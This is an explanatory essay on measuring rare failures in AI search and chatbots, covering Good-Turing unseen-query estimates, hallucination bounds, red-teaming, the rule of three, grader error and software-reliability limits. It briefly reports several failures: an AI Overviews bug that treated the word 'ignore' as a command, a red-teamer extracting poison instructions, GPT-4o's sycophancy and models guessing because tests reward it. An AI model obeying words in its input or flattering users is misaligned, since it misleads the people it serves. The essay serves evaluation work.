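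Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports the latest restatement of the figure, by John Mueller of Google. According to the reporter's notes, Mueller said the share of unseen queries was around 15% every time Google recalculated it. He had thought AI systems might raise it, but they hadn't.

At nearly 14 billion searches a day, 15% is about 2 billion new searches daily. A test set drawn from past searches should miss at least 15% of traffic, because it contains only a small part of the record that Google checks against. This assumes that Google counts every search, including repeats. If it counts each different query once, the new share of traffic would be lower. Google's short statements also don't specify how far back the record goes or whether a misspelling of an old query counts as new.

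The share of queries that are new has stayed at 15% while Google's record has grown. If people always drew from the same distribution of queries, that share should fall as the record got longer. With an α of 0.7, doubling the record would cut it from 15% to about 12%. The steady 15% suggests that people keep coming up with new things to search for, which is roughly Mueller's explanation too.

### Evidence from search and chat logs

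*Anatomy of the Long Tail* (Goel, Broder and colleagues, 2010) analysed about 2.6 billion searches that nearly 60 million people made on Yahoo in September 2008, and counted 512 million different queries. At most 512 million queries appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate for that month is at most 20%. The true figure for Yahoo may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers merged simple variants of the same query and left out people who made fewer than ten searches.

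They also examined who sends the rare queries and found that nearly everybody has some unusual interests, so untested queries are not confined to a few eccentric users. If a company tested enough of the most popular queries to cover 95% of searches, then for one user in five, more than a tenth of their searches would still fall outside the test set. Raising coverage to 96% would reduce this to about one user in seven.

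Testers can do the same counts for chatbots with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. But a chatbot query includes the conversation before it, and conversations rarely repeat. After a message or two, nearly every query is unique and the Good-Turing estimate approaches 100%. The estimate is then of little use, and testers need a looser way of matching queries.

### Why longer queries repeat less often

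Search is becoming more like chat in this respect. Mohan (2026) confirms in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and that people are sending more short queries and more long ones.

Longer queries repeat less often because people can combine details in so many ways. In an interview that PPC Land (2026) covered, Reid described someone who wants an inexpensive restaurant for five people, including children and a vegan. That person would once have typed "restaurants in New York", as would thousands of others, but can now describe what they need. Ten group sizes, four price levels, five diets, 50 neighbourhoods and seven days of the week make 70,000 combinations. If 70,000 people a day asked for a restaurant this way, each combination would come up once a day on average. Some would be much more popular,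 but differences in wording would split even those into many separate queries.

Follow-up questions add to the variety, since a common message such as "What about Sunday?" can come after many different conversations. Images add to it too, since two people will almost never submit the same photograph. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage Numbers After One Year* (2026) reports that follow-ups in AI Mode rose by more than 40% a month in the United States, and that more than one in six AI Mode searches use voice, images or video.

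Google's report gives no repeat rate for AI Mode. Mueller's steady 15% may describe mostly ordinary searches, so it may not count against the idea that repeats are becoming rarer.

### Whether a new wording is a new problem

An obvious objection is that new wording does not make a query a new kind of problem. A language model that can name the capital of France will do so however someone phrases the question. If the model generalises well, its test results also apply to many queries outside the test set, and the unseen share greatly overstates how much the tester doesn't know.

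The objection is largely right about exact wording. A tester can allow for it by applying Good-Turing to requests instead of wordings. If merging all the paraphrases in the sample of a million queries leaves only 60,000 requests that appear once, the estimated unseen share falls from 35% to 6%.

But the result depends on how broadly the tester groups the queries. If "questions about food" is a single group, testing a query about egg recipes counts as covering the question of how many rocks to eat. Ideally, each group would contain queries that succeed or fail together, but testers usually can't identify those groups until they have found the failures.

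A failure region is a group of queries that fail for the same reason, and its size is the share of traffic those queries make up. Generalisation can make failures easier to find by joining rare queries into a larger region. If 10,000 wordings of a question each account for one query in a billion and all fail for the same reason, together they form a region that covers one query in 100,000. A tester needs to try only one of those wordings to discover the problem.

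A region's boundary may not follow any grouping that a tester would think of. In 2026 Google expanded AI Overviews to define many more words in many more languages. When people searched for the word "ignore", the system treated it as a command instead of a word to define. Reid described the bug in a podcast interview reported by PPC Land (2026) and said Google had fixed it. Looking up a word is an ordinary search, and a tester could have checked thousands of other definitions without finding anything wrong. The failure affected a word that can also be an instruction to a language model, and a list of topics would not have separated such words from the rest.

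### Whether rare queries fail more often

Evidence from older search engines suggests that rare queries do worse than common ones, so a tester who estimates the overall failure rate from common queries alone will probably get a figure that is too low. Downey, Dumais and Horvitz defined a rare query as one that had not appeared in the previous week of their data. People clicked on a result after 49.5% of rare queries, compared with 58.0% of the others, and tried another query after 44.8% of rare queries, compared with 33.4% of the others.

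Rare wording and a rare need could each explain this. Downey, Dumais and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding the Relationship between Searchers’ Queries and Information Goals*, tried to separate them, using the last result someone clicked in a session as a sign of what that person wanted. This is the share of queries that led straight to a click on a result:

| | Common goal | Rare goal |
|---|---|---|
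| Common query | 77.1% | 62.7% |
| Rare query | 57.0% | 58.3% |

Rare wording hurt search results even when people wanted a common page, but this was in 2006, when search engines looked for pages containing every word of the query. Language models are much better at recognising paraphrases, so the effect of wording is probably smaller now.

The effect of a rare goal may have lasted better. People looking for a common page succeeded with their first query 64% of the time, compared with 27% for a rare page. Success meant clicking a result and not searching again, so these rates are only indirect evidence about whether an AI answer would be true. The researchers checked whether query length could explain their results on rare queries, and found that rarity mattered more.

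There is also a theoretical reason to expect language models to make more errors about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala applied the Good-Turing estimate to a model's training data to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from a rule. It has three steps:

1. The share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact the data lacks.
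2. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text, will produce statements absent from its training data about that often.
3. The model can't tell which of those statements are true, and there are vastly more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of them will be false.

This leads to a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

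If half of the facts of some type appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of its statements of that type. This bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or that follow from rules, such as arithmetic.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, they expect a model to get at least 20% wrong after its initial training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Later training can reduce such errors, but they argue that it often fails to do so because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing.

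Later work has mostly supported the connection while showing its limits. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that hallucination depends on the share of facts seen once and on miscalibration. But the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers gave up on precise coefficients. *Innovation* (2026) derives further lower bounds on hallucination. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats that the theory covers only arbitrary facts, such as the publication date of *The Shining*.

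This doesn't prove that rare queries get worse answers from today's products. The bound applies most directly to a model after its initial training, and Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination isn't inevitable. Later training can reduce it, and so can looking facts up, which AI search products do. A fact that is rare in the training data is also different from a query that is rare in traffic. When an unknown person becomes famous, millions may ask about someone who barely appears in the training data, while a strangely worded question may be about a fact that appears on thousands of pages.

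A company with a query log can measure the difference by grading responses to a random sample of common queries and a random sample of queries that appear only once. Suppose a developer tests the million most common queries in the Zipf example and finds that they fail once in a million responses. At a billion queries a day, the tested queries produce about 676 failures a day. If the untested queries fail at the same rate, they add 324 more. If they fail ten times as often, they add 3,240, and about 83% of all failures come from queries the developer never tested.

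## Choosing test queries and reading a clean result

A developer can't test every query, and its choice of queries limits what the results can show. The test queries can be a random sample of traffic, a set picked because the queries are hard or the stakes are high, or red-teamers' attempts to make the product fail.

The share of responses that fail in a random sample of production traffic is a fair estimate of the failure rate after release, as long as the traffic doesn't change much. But a sample small enough to grade will usually miss rare failures.

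A curated set turns up many more failures for the same amount of grading. But it can't show how often failures occur in traffic, because nobody knows how often users send queries like the ones in the set. It can also be a poor guide to whether a failure is becoming more common. Williams and colleagues compared a uniform sample of ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real queries that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

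Red-teaming shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a red-teamer's 200th attempt gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The failure rate for ordinary users isn't 1 in 200, because they don't spend hours refining the same request. But the developer now knows about a failure that a million ordinary queries might not have revealed.

### Red-teaming that finds nothing

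A red-team campaign that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats the whole campaign as one trial, however many queries it contains, because each attempt builds on the ones before. The value of a clean result depends on how much more often the same campaign would find a failure in an unsafe model than in an acceptable one.

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Failures in five independent campaigns of this second kind would cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, still less than one failure of the first kind. A red team can measure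 its success rate against unsafe models by attacking a reference model that it knows has the fault. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teaming succeeds against them.

Testers who see an agent fail at each separate step can also underestimate the risk from someone who keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they can be equally confident of that limit for only 10 attempts.

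### Recovering a traffic rate from a stratified sample

A tester can oversample high-stakes queries and still get a traffic rate by dividing traffic into groups, which statisticians call strata, and weighting each group by its share of traffic. With two strata:

traffic failure rate = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of traffic, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. Suppose health questions make up 2% of a chatbot's traffic, and the tester checks for false answers to 10,000 random health queries and 10,000 random other queries.

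| Stratum | Share of traffic | Responses graded | False answers | Failure rate | False answers a day, at 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Everything else | 98% | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 294,000 |

The failure rate in traffic is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0003 = 0.000494, or about 1 in 2,000. Dividing the 103 false answers by the 20,000 responses would give about 1 in 200, which is ten times too high.

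An ordinary random sample of 20,000 queries would have contained about 400 health queries and four false health answers, so the stratified sample gives a much better estimate of the health rate. It doesn't improve the overall estimate, though, because more than half of the false answers come from the other stratum, where the tester saw only three. With so few, the true rate there could easily be anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 in 10,000.

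The weights must come from traffic records, and the queries in each stratum must be a random sample of that part of the traffic. A set of hard health questions written by doctors meets neither condition, so weighting its results can't give the failure rate in real traffic. Testers can also give every query its own weight, a method called importance sampling.

### The rule of three

Often a test finds no failures at all. This doesn't mean the failure rate is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate is likely to be:

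1. With a failure rate of p and independent failures, the chance that all n responses pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), as before.
2. Find the value of p for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time: e^(−np) = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives np = −ln(0.05) = 2.996.

So:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is slightly lower. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses this limit and finds that 2,995 clean results are enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

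| Clean results | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 4,326 | 1 in 1,400 | 690,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 21 million | 1 in 7 million | 140 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The second row uses the number of questions in SimpleQA. A product that answered that many random queries without a failure could still fail about 690,000 times a day. The fifth row corresponds to Google's 2024 figure for content policy violations. Google would need a clean random sample of about 21 million unique queries to establish that rate. A person grading one response a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take 175 years to check them.

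A 95% limit means that a product with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below the limit. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/n. If the tester finds one failure, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

Developers usually test for several kinds of failure at once, which makes it more likely that at least one of the limits is wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error among the kinds of failure. A developer that checks 20 kinds would allow 0.25% for each, which would raise the limit from 3/n to 6/n. It would therefore need twice as many responses to make the same claim about each kind.

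Small tests can still be useful for common failures. Kaur calculates that 299 clean results are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Most of the eight published test sets she examined are close to that size or larger. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 520 queries would show no failures 95% of the time.

### When the rule of three applies

The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

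- The queries are a random sample of the traffic the product will receive.
- Each response is an independent chance to see a failure.
- The grader recognises every failure.
- The developer releases the same product that it tested.
- The tester decides the sample size in advance and counts every result.

Testers often break the independence assumption by repeating queries. Running 10,000 queries ten times each leaves the limit on rare-input failures at 3/10,000. Similar wordings cause much the same problem. Kaur gives a standard correction for queries that come in groups of m:

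effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, a set of 520 queries provides about as much information as 153 independent ones. She warns that this is an approximation. When the difference matters, she recommends using a statistical model of the groups.

Sampling over too short a period has a similar effect when failures cluster in time. If a fault affects the whole product on certain days, a million queries from a single day provide only one observation of it.

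Published results do not always make clear what is being counted. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts, not responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of such prompts that sometimes produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad.

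Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for running each test prompt many times. He found that models with similar scores after a few tries per prompt could have quite different failure rates when he sampled the same prompts many more times. Repeated sampling is good at finding rare-output failures. He treats the repeated responses as independent but acknowledges that they may not be, in which case his margins of error would be too small.

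### Why a clean curated set gives no limit

The rule of three doesn't apply to a curated set because the queries aren't a random sample of traffic. A product could answer 10,000 difficult medical and legal test questions without a single false answer, yet give a false answer to every question about recent sports results. If sports questions like these make up 5% of a billion daily queries, the product will give 50 million false answers a day. Adding more medical and legal questions to the test wouldn't reveal this.

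One reason to test with hard questions is that a product that does well on them should do even better on easy ones. This is a reasonable assumption for failures that come from a lack of ability, but less so for failures with some other cause, such as the satirical page behind the rocks answer.

Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts therefore don't represent normal traffic, though they may be closer to what attackers send than these ordinary queries are.

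Recent guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, deals with part of this problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test set (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test set contains only some of those questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating and what they are assuming.

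Even if a test score generalises to similar questions, it doesn't measure accuracy on real traffic unless those are the questions users send. A good score on hard chemistry questions may generalise to other hard chemistry questions but be little use for predicting how well a chatbot handles ordinary queries.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on running evaluations, excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. Kaur proposes that developers publish the number of independent trials, what counts as a trial, the number of failures and the upper limit for each kind of harm. In nine public documents from leading developers, she found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

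### How grader errors swamp rare failures

A grader can miss a failure or raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable response. False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare, because nearly all responses are acceptable.

Suppose a developer tests 10 million responses, and 1 in 100,000 contains dangerous advice. The grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable responses.

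| | Responses | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged responses are dangerous, and the measured failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent for most purposes, but it is far too inaccurate to measure a rate this low. Even if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, about half of this grader's alarms would be false, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds.

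If the tester knows how often the grader makes each mistake, there is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this correction gives a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. But if the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 1.01 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected failure rate is below zero. To estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about 10 million acceptable responses, as many as in the whole test. The number of false alarms also varies by about 100 from one sample to the next by chance, which is more than the 90 real alarms.

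Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to AI recommendations of films, businesses and products. For films, the researchers estimated one of the grader's error rates from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an older result from epidemiology that the correction can increase an estimate's average error.

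A tester who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some threshold can adjust the threshold instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with a small set of human labels. This works for common failures. But in the example, a product with a failure rate at the threshold of 1 in 100,000 would get about 10,090 flags, and a product that never fails would get 10,000, so the tester could not reliably tell them apart.

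Missed failures are a bigger problem for a clean result. If a grader catches a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI grader for customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a grader caught a fifth of all failures, 4,326 clean results would be consistent with up to about 3.5 million failures a day instead of 690,000. If the grader does not recognise a type of failure, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o, a clean result puts no limit on how often that failure occurs.

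### What a second review can fix

False alarms are usually handled by having people review the flagged responses. Reviewing 10,090 responses at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or roughly eight weeks for one person. This is manageable, and if the reviewers make no mistakes, they will be left with the 90 real failures.

The second reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false failures to the 90 real ones. They should also judge each response without seeing the first grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI grader's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it.

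Reviewing flagged responses can't recover the 10 failures that the first grader missed. These are mixed in with nearly 10 million acceptable responses, so reviewers would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. A developer can estimate how many failures the grader misses by giving it responses already known to be bad. But somebody has already found those failures, and the grader may be worse at spotting new ones.

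The second reviewer can also be another AI model. If it were as accurate as the first grader and made independent mistakes, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 10 and keep 81 of the 90 real failures. But the two models may misjudge the same responses. If the second grader repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 1,000 would remain.

### The argument that testing can't show extreme reliability

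Engineers faced these limits well before language models existed. Two 1993 papers argued that testing alone can't show software is reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs, such as flying an airliner. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from these premises:

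1. The software must have a very low chance of failing, such as one in a billion on a ten-hour flight.
2. Testers treat it as a black box, which means that they see only inputs and outputs.
3. The test conditions match real use, and the chance of failure per input stays the same.
4. A test takes about as long as real operation, and testers can afford only a few copies of the system.

A system that just meets this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. A tester with one copy would expect to wait over 1.1 million years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years.

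Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a test with no failures. If the person had no earlier information and the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

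The fourth premise is much weaker for chatbots, because a company can run a model on thousands of machines at once. Butler and Finelli allow for this, and calculate that just 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. For a chatbot, showing a failure rate below 1 in a billion takes 3 billion clean results, which is three days of traffic for a product with a billion queries a day. Generating that many responses is expensive but possible.

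Grading them is harder, because the grader in the earlier example would produce 3 million false alarms. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also noticed that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the grader could be trusted.

The third premise is also doubtful for chatbots, but this makes the problem worse. People's queries change, and a company may replace the model within months, so the results of even a very long test may not apply to the product people use later.

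The first premise does not apply to every failure. If a company can accept a wrong sports score in one of every 1,000 responses, it needs only about 3,000 clean results. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people often cited their paper for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, although they had never set one. How low a failure rate a company can demonstrate depends on the product, the evidence and the company's budget.

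### Using evidence from before the test

One reply is that testers usually have some evidence before a test begins. A developer may have years of records from an earlier model, and can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with the results of a new test.

Suppose the earlier model gave dangerous advice once in 10 million responses. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the new model has the same rate and a 10% chance that its rate is much worse, at 1 in 10,000. After 50,000 clean results on random traffic, the chance of the worse rate falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if the worse rate were 1 in a million, the same test would only reduce its chance from 10% to 9.6%. The test can provide strong evidence against a large deterioration, but the belief that the rate is as low as 1 in 10 million comes almost entirely from the earlier model.

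This makes the similarity between the two models crucial. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software were. They also showed that a good record is weak evidence. If a company's method has succeeded with all ten of its earlier products, someone with no other information should expect an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed with the next. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for a safety-critical system.

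Earlier language models provide some useful evidence about how a new one will behave. When Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, their method did no better overall than assuming the rates would be the same as the previous model's. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An update to an existing model can also introduce a serious fault, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

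How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one unnecessarily. The regulator initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, which is unsafe, or 1 in 20,000, which is acceptable. It would need about 92,000 clean results before approving the release.

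### Arguments from design

Another reply is that engineers can look inside the system. If they can prove that a program meets its specification, they don't need to wait a billion hours to see if it fails. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that proofs can help, but noted that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. They added in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence that a program may have no faults. Having no faults is a realistic hope for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code.

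Developers cannot realistically prove that a chatbot never gives a false or harmful answer, because they would first need an exact definition of a false or harmful answer to any possible question. Arguments based on a system's design work better for the ordinary software around the model. If Google decides never to show an AI overview for a particular list of queries, engineers can check the code that enforces the list. Users will then get no bad overviews for those queries, however unreliable the model is, but they could still get them for queries that nobody thought to list.

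### Adding independent safeguards

The most practical response is to make the system depend less on any one part. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety also had to have separate protection.

A chatbot company can do something similar by adding a filter that checks answers before users see them. If the model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of those dangerous responses, users will see dangerous advice once in 10 million responses. At a billion queries a day, that is 100 times a day. If the filter instead misses 1 in 10, because it tends to fail in the same cases as the model, users will see dangerous advice 10,000 times a day.

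Failures like this tend to coincide in ordinary software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program, written by different programmers, each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same is probably true of a chatbot and its filter, especially if the company builds both from similar models.

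Testing the two parts separately still requires a large sample. To show that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers, the company needs to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. If the model produces one dangerous answer in 10,000 responses, collecting 3,000 takes about 30 million random responses. The company would need the same number of clean results to show directly that the complete system fails less than once in 10 million responses.

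Red-teamers can collect dangerous answers with much less effort, and running the filter on them may reveal a shared weakness. But those answers aren't a random sample of the dangerous answers ordinary users would receive, so the filter could miss a different share in real use.

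## Estimating what remains after failures are found and fixed

Developers repair the failures they find in testing, so the released product should fail less often than the tested one. How much less often depends on the sizes of the product's failure regions, which are groups of queries that fail for the same reason. Random testing tends to find the large regions first, so developers can repair every known failure and still release a product with hundreds of small regions that nobody has found.

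### What a round of testing leaves behind

Suppose a tester runs n queries drawn at random from production traffic, and developers then repair every failure region that the test turned up. Assume for now that every query in a region fails, that each repair fixes the whole region and that no repair does any damage elsewhere. The expected failure rate afterwards can be worked out like this:

1. A region of size p makes up a share p of traffic, so a random query misses it with probability 1 − p.
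2. All n queries miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.
3. A region that the test misses goes on causing failures at a rate of p. On average, it therefore adds p × (1 − p)^n to the remaining failure rate.
4. Setting the derivative of this to zero gives a peak at p = 1/(n + 1), or about 1/n. The value there is about 1/(e × n).
5. If there are N regions, together they can add at most N times that amount.

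So:

expected remaining failure rate ≤ about N ÷ (e × n)

With 1,000 regions and a million tests, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 2,718,000, or about 0.037%. At a billion queries a day, that is about 368,000 failures a day.

The table shows how much a single region contributes, depending on its size, after a million tests.

| Size of region | Failures a day before testing, at 1 billion queries | Chance that the test misses it | Expected failures a day after repairs |
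|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99% | 10 |

In the worst case, each of the 1,000 regions is hit by one query in a million, and the product fails a million times a day before testing. A million tests find about 632 of the regions. Fixing those cuts the failure rate by about 63%, and the other 368 still cause about 368,000 failures a day.

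If a test of a million queries had found no failures, the 95% upper limit would have been about 3,000 failures a day. The repaired product has not passed such a test, and it can fail at more than 100 times that rate.

### Why further testing pays less and less

Regions are probably not all the same size. Suppose instead that the 1,000 regions range in size from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, with about 167 in each tenfold range.

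| Tests | Regions found and repaired | Remaining failures a day, at 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 million |
| 10,000 | 58 | 4.6 million |
| 100,000 | 208 | 724,000 |
| 1 million | 375 | 72,000 |
| 10 million | 542 | 7,200 |
| 100 million | 708 | 720 |

After a million tests, about 72,000 failures a day remain, roughly a fifth of the worst case. But each further reduction takes more tests. Going from 100,000 tests to a million leads to 167 repairs that prevent about 650,000 failures a day, while the next nine million tests lead to another 167 repairs that prevent only 65,000.

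From 100,000 tests onwards, the remaining failure rate in this table is very close to 72 ÷ n. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that large software systems generally behave this way, with a failure rate of about k ÷ n after n tests, where k is a constant. The chance that any one fault survives testing falls much faster, at an exponential rate. But some faults in a large system cause failures more often than others, and once testing has removed the more frequent ones, slightly rarer ones cause most of the remaining failures. A program with only a few faults would improve faster.

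In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in fuzzing, a method of searching for security flaws by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find each additional bug within 24 hours, the tester might need to double the number of machines again. Their evidence comes from over four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs.

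In real debugging, the failure rate can fall even more slowly than k/t. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired as they tested it. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, only 3.6 times as long after nearly 12 times as much testing.

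### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

The best-known data on the sizes of software faults come from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 analysed failure reports for nine of the company's products. He sorted the faults into eight classes by how long one user would run the product, on average, before encountering a given fault. Littlewood reprints the results, and Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, average them over the nine products and calculate how many failures each class causes.

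| Average time for one user to encounter a given fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults were so rare that one user would encounter each only once in 5,000 years. The two rarest classes made up 61.6% of the faults but caused 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common classes made up 1.4% of the faults and caused 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was much the same for all nine products.

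Applying the survival formula to these averages, we estimate that if IBM had repaired every fault that appeared in 50 years of combined use, it would have removed about 13% of the faults and 82% of the failures. After 500 years, it would have removed 42% of the faults and 96% of the failures. Ten times as much use would therefore have cut the remaining failure rate by a factor of about four.

A failure that occurs once in 18 million chatbot responses would affect a user who sends ten queries a day about once every 5,000 years. At a billion queries a day across all users, it would happen about 55 times a day.

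Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should choose tests to match expected use. They calculate that such tests are 21 times as effective at reducing how often a program fails as tests designed to cover every part of the code. But they count all failures as equally bad. If one of the rarest faults could kill somebody, a company might reasonably spend more on finding it than its frequency alone would justify.

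### How the bound compares with real programs

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives the N ÷ (e × n) bound with running time in place of the number of tests. Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, that people keep using the program in the same way, and that engineers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

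They also worked out how pessimistic the bound is likely to be. It is exact only if all the faults are the same size. If their sizes are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true remaining rate is about a quarter of the bound. For most realistic software, they expected the true rate to be at least a tenth of the bound.

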